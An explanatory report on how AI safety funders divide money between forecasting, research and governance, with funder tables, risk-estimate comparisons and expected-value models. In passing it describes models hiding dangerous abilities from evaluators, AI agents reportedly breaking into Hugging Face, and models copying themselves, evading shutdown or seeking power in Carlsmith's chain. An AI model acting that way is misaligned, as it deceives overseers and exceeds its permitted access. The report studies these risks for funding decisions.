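# How AI safety funders divide money between forecasting, technical research and governance when the size of the risk is unknown

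## Who pays for AI safety work, and what does the money buy?

AI safety work is research, policy advice and training that aims to lower the chance of very large harms from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field worry that AI will be used to make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that humans will lose control of AI systems. The most extreme harm they consider is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gives more than all the other philanthropic funders with known budgets combined.

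AI safety funders have to divide their money between forecasting where AI is heading, technical research and governance, while informed people disagree widely about how large the danger is and when it might arrive.

### The kinds of work

Technical safety research is research on AI systems themselves, meant to make them behave as intended or to detect when they do not. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended. Other research groups draw on several funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, gathered over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing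 Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Governance work is research, advice, advocacy and institution-building on laws, standards, company policies and international agreements about AI. For example, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, receives money from the Astralis Foundation, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors.

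Forecasting and measurement work produces information about how AI is developing. In judgmental forecasting, people estimate the probability of future events and later score their estimates against what happened. Measurement tracks what AI systems can already do, how much computing power goes into them and how much revenue they generate. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes such data and runs benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), received a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four.

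Capacity building supplies the people and organisations that all the other work needs. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on the effects of advanced AI, received $25.6 million in general support for three years from Coefficient Giving in 2025.

These kinds of work overlap. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, has headings for technical research, governance and policy, and capacity building, but none for forecasting, according to Research Connect's grants listing, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, and Ohio State's notes on a funding event, *Event Recap*. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy reported on Epoch AI together with its governance grants, while its technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, which would ordinarily count as measurement. The same review announced a separate Forecasting programme,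 which has since closed. Anyone who wants to know what share of the money buys information about AI, rather than safer systems or better rules, has to sort the grants by hand.

Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sorts AI safety work by purpose in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS). Her categories are visibility into what the most advanced systems can do, safeguards against the worst risks, and a supply of trained people. The safeguards include both research on detecting misaligned behaviour and think tanks that work on policy.

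### How a grant is supposed to lead to a result

Tuna also said that, when a grant looks risky, her organisation wants evidence that someone has a credible theory of change. This means the steps by which they expect the grant to lead to the result the funder wants, and the assumption behind each step. For example, a hypothetical $2 million grant would go to a team that wants to build a test for hidden abilities, where an AI model can help with something dangerous but performs badly when evaluators check.

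1. The team hires four researchers for two years. This assumes that capable people are available and would otherwise have done something less useful.
2. The researchers build a test that catches models hiding what they can do. This assumes that the problem is solvable in two years, and that a method developed on today's models still works on stronger ones.
3. AI companies run the test before they release a model. This assumes that they give the team enough access and that the test is cheap enough to fit a release schedule.
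4. A company that sees a bad result delays the release or repairs the model. This assumes that its managers will accept a commercial loss on the strength of a test that may be wrong.
5. Fewer dangerous releases make a catastrophe less likely. This assumes that hidden abilities are a real route to catastrophe, and that no competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later.

Within two years, the funder can see whether the team hired well and probably whether the test works. It may not find out whether a company would hold back a product because of the test until a company faces that choice. The last assumption, about the size of the danger, is even harder to check, and no grant report will settle it. Governance and forecasting grants depend on their own series of assumptions, in which a legislator or a funder has to act instead of a company, and they end with the same assumption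 about the danger.

### How one funder came to lead the field

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. By Tuna's account, the couple had no preconceived ideas about where to give. Most of the advice they got was to follow their passions, but they wanted research on causes instead. The joint project launched as Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still has no staff, so Coefficient Giving's employees investigate and recommend the grants that the couple's money funds. They choose causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and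 tractability (how much further money could achieve).

Open Philanthropy started making AI grants in 2015, when the field was small. The couple's early gifts included $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Karnofsky explained part of the reasoning in 2016. He saw at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years.

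His figure is an early example of an AI timeline, an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a probability for each year. The case for early grants depended on there being very few other funders and on the chance of transformative AI arriving soon being too large to ignore, even if it was unlikely. Ten years later, in September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety and biosecurity wrote that their own timelines had shortened and that many experts now think transformative AI may come within the next few years.

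Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, linking the change to its wish to advise many donors rather than mainly one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed over $1 billion across all its causes that year, the most in its history (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Tuna put the amount from other donors at over $200 million.

### The funders and their sums

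The most recent public count of AI safety giving comes from Manifund, a platform for open grant proposals and one of the smaller funders. It updated the figures below, which are in millions of dollars, on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's own projection |
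| OpenAI Foundation | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss non-profit that also invests | 30 | 100 | Funder's upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 | Funder's plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations, main round only |
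| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 | Funder's expectation for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 | Private communication to the compiler |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Compiler's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 | Compiler's extrapolation to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | no figure | 10 | Compiler's estimate from a multi-year pledge |
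| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 | Compiler's extrapolation to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | Remaining money of its predecessor | 1.2 | 4 | Money left when the predecessor closed |

The compiler also estimated the 2025 figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. The last 2025 row shows the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds closed in August 2026 and replaced.

The columns total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%. Both totals are rough because some money is counted twice. BlueDot, for instance, passes on part of what larger funders give it. The fall in share also overstates how far the field has moved away from one couple's fortune, because Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, nearly half of it. Most of the money from the largest new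 funder, the OpenAI Foundation, is still only promised. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber defence and young people's use of AI as well as the safety of models. By November it had not published a list of the grants.

The $409 million in Coefficient Giving's row is the sum of published grants from two of its funds: $324 million from Navigating Transformative AI and $85 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk. The organisation reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total above $1 billion for 2026, but these figures are for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", a description that leaves out governance. The two series therefore measure different things, though both show giving rising steeply. By the autumn, the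 published lists for 2026 had reached only about $287 million and omitted the Resolution grant, while Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. Publication probably lags far behind commitment, so outsiders cannot yet verify most of the expected $1 billion.

The smaller figures can be uncertain. Longview, for example, first gave its 2025 total as over $50 million. A staff member later put it at over $60 million, which is the number in the table. A job advertisement in August 2026 listed the total as over $75 million, but that covered all of Longview's causes, not only AI.

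More money may be on the way. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in an interview that he expects new wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). This projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen (2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

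Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on those companies' share prices. Redwood Research, for example, a technical laboratory that Coefficient Giving supports, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth already depends on AI. Funders have taken some precautions against conflicts of interest. Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. Coefficient Giving now by default donates any equity it receives from investing in AI companies to a malaria charity, and Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. These measures limit the temptation to go easy on a company, but they don't protect grantees if a crash halves their funder's fortune.

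### One budget and a risk nobody can measure

Some philanthropic causes have measurable results. A 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh. After the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found that lead in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving uses this case as an example of a measurable goal, but concedes that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for individual grants are less useful for some catastrophic risks. For those risks, it sets intermediate goals and uses judgement to rank grants against one another. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after Resolution spends its $160 million.

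AI risk involves deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. An insurer does not know which houses will burn, but it has records of past fires and an accepted method for setting premiums from them. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and people who have studied the risk for years still disagree about which considerations should count in estimating it.

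Suppose the funder of the invented $2 million grant gives the first four steps chances of 90%, 40%, 50% and 50%, each on the condition that the steps before it succeed. The test then has a 9% chance of changing a company's decision. Suppose also that changing the decision would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe from hidden abilities. If that risk is 1%, the grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by 9 in 100,000. If the risk is 0.01%, the grant lowers it by 9 in 10 million. Two grantmakers who agree on everything about the team, the test and the companies could therefore value the grant a hundredfold differently because they disagree about the size of the risk.

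Forecasting, technical research and governance compete for one budget, and the value of each depends on a risk that nobody can measure directly. Money that renews Epoch AI's data work cannot also pay an alignment researcher at Resolution or a policy adviser in Geneva. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones, partly because it has too few staff to investigate them.

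## How far apart are the estimates of the risk, and how accurate have the forecasters been?

The two grantmakers in the invented example disagreed a hundredfold about the size of the risk. Some real estimates differ by more than that, partly because people are answering different questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how people forecast, ran a tournament on the subject between June and October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts on short-run questions, such as who will win a foreign election, have scored among the best in past tournaments. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other large risks, and about 30 of them specialized in AI.

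Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue, and in the fourth each team saw what the other teams had forecast. Participants wrote over five million words explaining their forecasts, and FRI paid prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon enough to reward the forecaster for accuracy, so for the distant questions FRI rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would forecast, a method it calls reciprocal scoring.

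FRI counted extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the median forecasts for AI as the cause:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
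| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The median AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's, so the same grant would look about eight times as valuable using the experts' estimate.

The experts were more pessimistic about some risks, but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Geologists and astronomers have a long record of such events, and the two groups used it in much the same way. They disagreed about dangers that have no such record.

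The experts and superforecasters also agreed that AI would become very capable. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Forecasters with low estimates of extinction risk argued that killing people in remote places would be extremely hard, that an AI system would gain little from it, and that governments would regulate dangerous systems. Those with high estimates replied that safety research was progressing more slowly than AI itself, that people would hand over critical systems to AI because it was efficient, and that one failure might be enough to cause extinction.

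The two groups' estimates changed little over four months of argument. Their median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% and 6% to 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio only fell from twelve to eight. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this change, because news at the time may have reassured the experts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither side had materially moved the other. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a wrong answer is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

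Some participants blamed the format instead. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was himself worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He also thought that 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The sample was unusual too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, as readers pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. The medians therefore describe the people who stayed, and probably don't represent the views of AI researchers or good forecasters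 in general.

FRI later tried a more intensive format, with 22 people who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The two groups barely converged, although Karger believes they understood each other's arguments well by the end. This suggests that too little time to talk was not the only reason the tournament's participants failed to converge.

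The two groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the risk, but both gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an additional $10,000 between existential risks. This was true before and after the debate. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first. Hadshar and FRI suggest that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the time, even though they did not think it should get the most money overall. Giving to AI safety has grown a great deal since 2022, so the same people might answer differently now.

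### Carlsmith's six steps and two surveys

Joseph Carlsmith used a different method for his estimate in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The AI systems he considered have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry out those plans.

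| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways, doing perhaps $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
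| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Breaking the risk into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but modest changes to the steps still change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%, a more than sixfold difference. Few people could defend choosing 40% over 50% on questions of this kind. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

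In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. The narrower event is part of the broader one and cannot be more likely, so at least some of these answers depended on the wording of the question.

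In a small 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of people working on long-term AI risk, four Open Philanthropy staff gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.06. Four people cannot represent an organisation, but their answers show that colleagues at one funder, who presumably read much of the same research, could differ eightfold.

### How much of the spread comes from the question

Bensinger asked about the chance of AI making the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship in which everybody survives could count as a bad outcome under that wording, but it would not count in FRI's tournament. The table below lists each estimate with the outcome it refers to. It also includes four estimates that Hadshar and FRI collected for comparison, from the philosopher Toby Ord, his critic James Fodor, a conference survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom,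 and the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Estimate | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy staff | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | No date | 6% to 50% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, broader wording | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No date | 5% |
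| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction from superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Population below 5,000 | 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus | AI failure that kills more than 95% of people | 2100 | 1.9% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Fodor | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 0.0005% |

The higher estimates are mostly for the broader outcomes, as expected. In FRI's tournament, the relative gap between experts and superforecasters was smaller over longer periods. The experts' median estimate for extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or change the economy as profoundly. On that assumption,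 the median superforecaster gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 and the median AI expert gave 7%.

The 22 people in the later exercise came closer still when FRI extended the period to a thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as AI causing the population to halve along with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group then gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI becomes dangerous. A sceptic who expects the danger to come later has less reason to want safety work this year, even if they have reason to want it eventually.

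The scale on which people answer can affect estimates even more than the definition. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median was 2%. It then showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number on offer. They may have meant only "very unlikely" rather than a particular number.

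An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but FRI had not run the comparison with either group when Karger discussed it in 2024. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would lower experts' estimates 600-fold.

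Differences in wording and dates cannot explain all of the gap between estimates. Ord and Fodor estimated the same outcome over the same period, and their numbers differ by a factor of 20,000.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Both groups had underestimated AI. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened:

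| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasts of spending were also low. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was about $65 million. A leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 alone at $63 million.

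On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

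Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts, but the median still did not beat the extended trend. This gives funders a reason to plot a trend line before commissioning a panel.

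FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A funder who knew which expert to listen to would therefore still have a good deal of doubt.

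In April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel about a measure from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates the longest software task an AI system can complete at a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The median expert forecast that the longest task at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR measured 3.1 hours, about nine-tenths of the forecast length, with almost eight months of the year left. Some of the experts may have answered before this measurement came out.

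The panel also forecast when the figure would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so the experts' date implies that the figure will double only about once every three years. After an earlier round, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters now give an earlier date than the experts, although in 2022 they were more sceptical than the experts about AI benchmarks.

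LEAP has also had problems with wording. In one question, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each description as the best match. A critic complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Readers could also easily mistake a forecast that 25% of panellists would choose "rapid" for a 25% chance of rapid progress. FRI revised its report after the criticism, as a reader acknowledged in a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

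AI has progressed more slowly than some forecasters expected. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. When they graded their own predictions, they found that progress had been slower than they had forecast. Most LEAP members expected much less progress than *AI 2027* describes, and Murphy and colleagues note that their forecasts also fell far short of warnings from the heads of AI companies. The actual pace has been between the typical expert's forecast and the pace described in *AI 2027*.

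In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the *AI 2027* forecasters' timelines slightly earlier. One milestone in their model is an AI system so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters may still have grounds to expect that milestone soon, even if events have lagged behind their scenario.

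### Why accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence about catastrophe

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results in the table. Multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress if the results were independent, but they are not, because a single surprise about language models could have produced all four. The experts still clearly did better on the speed of AI, but that does not by itself show that their 3% probability of extinction is more accurate than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

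In FRI's follow-up survey, the superforecasters who responded had a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When FRI told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The AI experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Agreeing on that date would therefore still leave the superforecasters a factor of six below the experts. The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a mathematics benchmark tests neither.

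The tournament's own data support this. FRI compared the accuracy of each participant's short-run forecasts, up to 2025, with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released after the tournament, and in May 2023 FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts. They mostly didn't. Forecasters on Metaculus reacted more strongly, raising their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later.

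In the exercise with 22 people, FRI looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides closer together. The best one was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

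Harder tests may be more informative than the usual benchmarks. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups' median estimates would converge to 20.5% and 18%. Success on day-long research tasks would hardly change the medians, because many forecasters already expected it by 2027. Forecasters who agree about acceleration can still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

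Forecasting researchers have looked for other ways to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. One is reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict other people's forecasts. Participants who scored best on it gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, at 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. Some evidence suggests that people who do well on this measure also make accurate short-run forecasts. However, the expert figure comes from only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage was in predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years. A reader of FRI's announcement noted that some forecasters with excellent recent records, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster, but acknowledged that these were only a handful of cases.

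Almost nobody has a scored record on questions of this kind. Luke Muehlhauser's literature review found no good data on long-range forecasters, according to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, and nobody knows whether skill at forecasting a year or two ahead carries over to decades. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments work by giving people feedback on their accuracy, but for existential risk that feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

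FRI expects the next group of answers in 2030, including one on whether AGI has arrived, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Waiting would hardly help show which group is right about extinction. Suppose a reader in 2022 thinks the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% are equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here in 2100, an outcome to which the superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%, the reader's confidence in the superforecasters' estimate should rise only from 50% to 50.7%.

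## How can a funder act without knowing how large the risk is?

Estimates of AI risk may not converge before the end of the century, but Coefficient Giving and other funders are already making grants. They can justify this by averaging the competing estimates, accepting that most grants will fail, dividing the budget between different sets of assumptions, or looking for grants that do some good whichever estimate is right.

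### Averaging the estimates

The expected value of a grant is the sum of the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates this with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of preventing none. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the funder considers them equally promising.

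Expected value can also handle a dispute about the probabilities themselves. Suppose a grantmaker has read two estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, 1% and 20%, and thinks each is equally likely to be right:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

In an equally weighted average of 20% and 1%, the high estimate contributes 10 of the 10.5 percentage points. Replacing the 1% with 0.01% would lower the average only to about 10%, while replacing the 20% with 10% would lower it to 5.5%. A grantmaker who gave the high estimate only a 10% chance of being right would still get an average of 2.9%, about two-thirds of it from the high estimate. A grantmaker who averages estimates should therefore spend most of their effort on judging how likely the high one is to be right.

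Averaging also shrinks disagreements. The two grantmakers in the invented example put the risk from hidden abilities at 1% and 0.01%. If each gave the other an even chance of being right, both would use 0.505%. The worried grantmaker would value the grant about half as much as before, and the sceptic about fifty times as much. The sceptic might object that anyone can sway an average by naming a large number. One alternative is the geometric mean, which for two estimates is the square root of their product. It gives 0.1% here, and 4.5% for the estimates of 1% and 20%. The geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions into one forecast, but a grantmaker who thinks 1% and 20% are equally likely to be right has to act on their average, 10.5%.

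A lower estimate changes the decision only if it puts the grant below the funding bar, the lowest expected return per dollar a funder will accept. In 2016, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, could save a year of life for about $100. At that price, $2 million, the size of the invented grant, would save 20,000 years of life. If the catastrophe were extinction, 8 billion people might lose 40 years each. The sceptic estimates that the grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by 9 in 10 million, which would save an expected 288,000 years of life. The worried grantmaker's estimate gives 28.8 million. Both figures are above 20,000, so both people would fund the test.

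Now suppose both discover that the team is a hundred times less likely to succeed than they thought. The grant is now worth 2,880 years to the sceptic and 288,000 to the other, so the sceptic should buy nets instead. A hundredfold disagreement about risk changes the decision only when one estimate makes the grant worth more than the nets and the other makes it worth less.

Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It treats this as a practical reason to sometimes prefer a safer grant to a riskier one with a higher estimated value. This matters for AI grants because an estimate built from a chain of five guessed probabilities could be too optimistic at each step.

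### Jones's model of what society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies expected value to a whole country. He starts with the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response, although Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

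In his model, a typical person earns income *y* over a period of ten years and spends *x* of it on reducing the risk. At the end of the period, humanity either goes extinct or survives. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming what is left, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises:

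δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove. N is the number of people who pay, and α is how quickly their spending works. In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that half of it is removable. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He gives no value to future generations.

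The best choice satisfies a simple formula:

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the formula gives 1.8%. Jones also solved the full model, changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Optimal spending, as a share of GDP each year |
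|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
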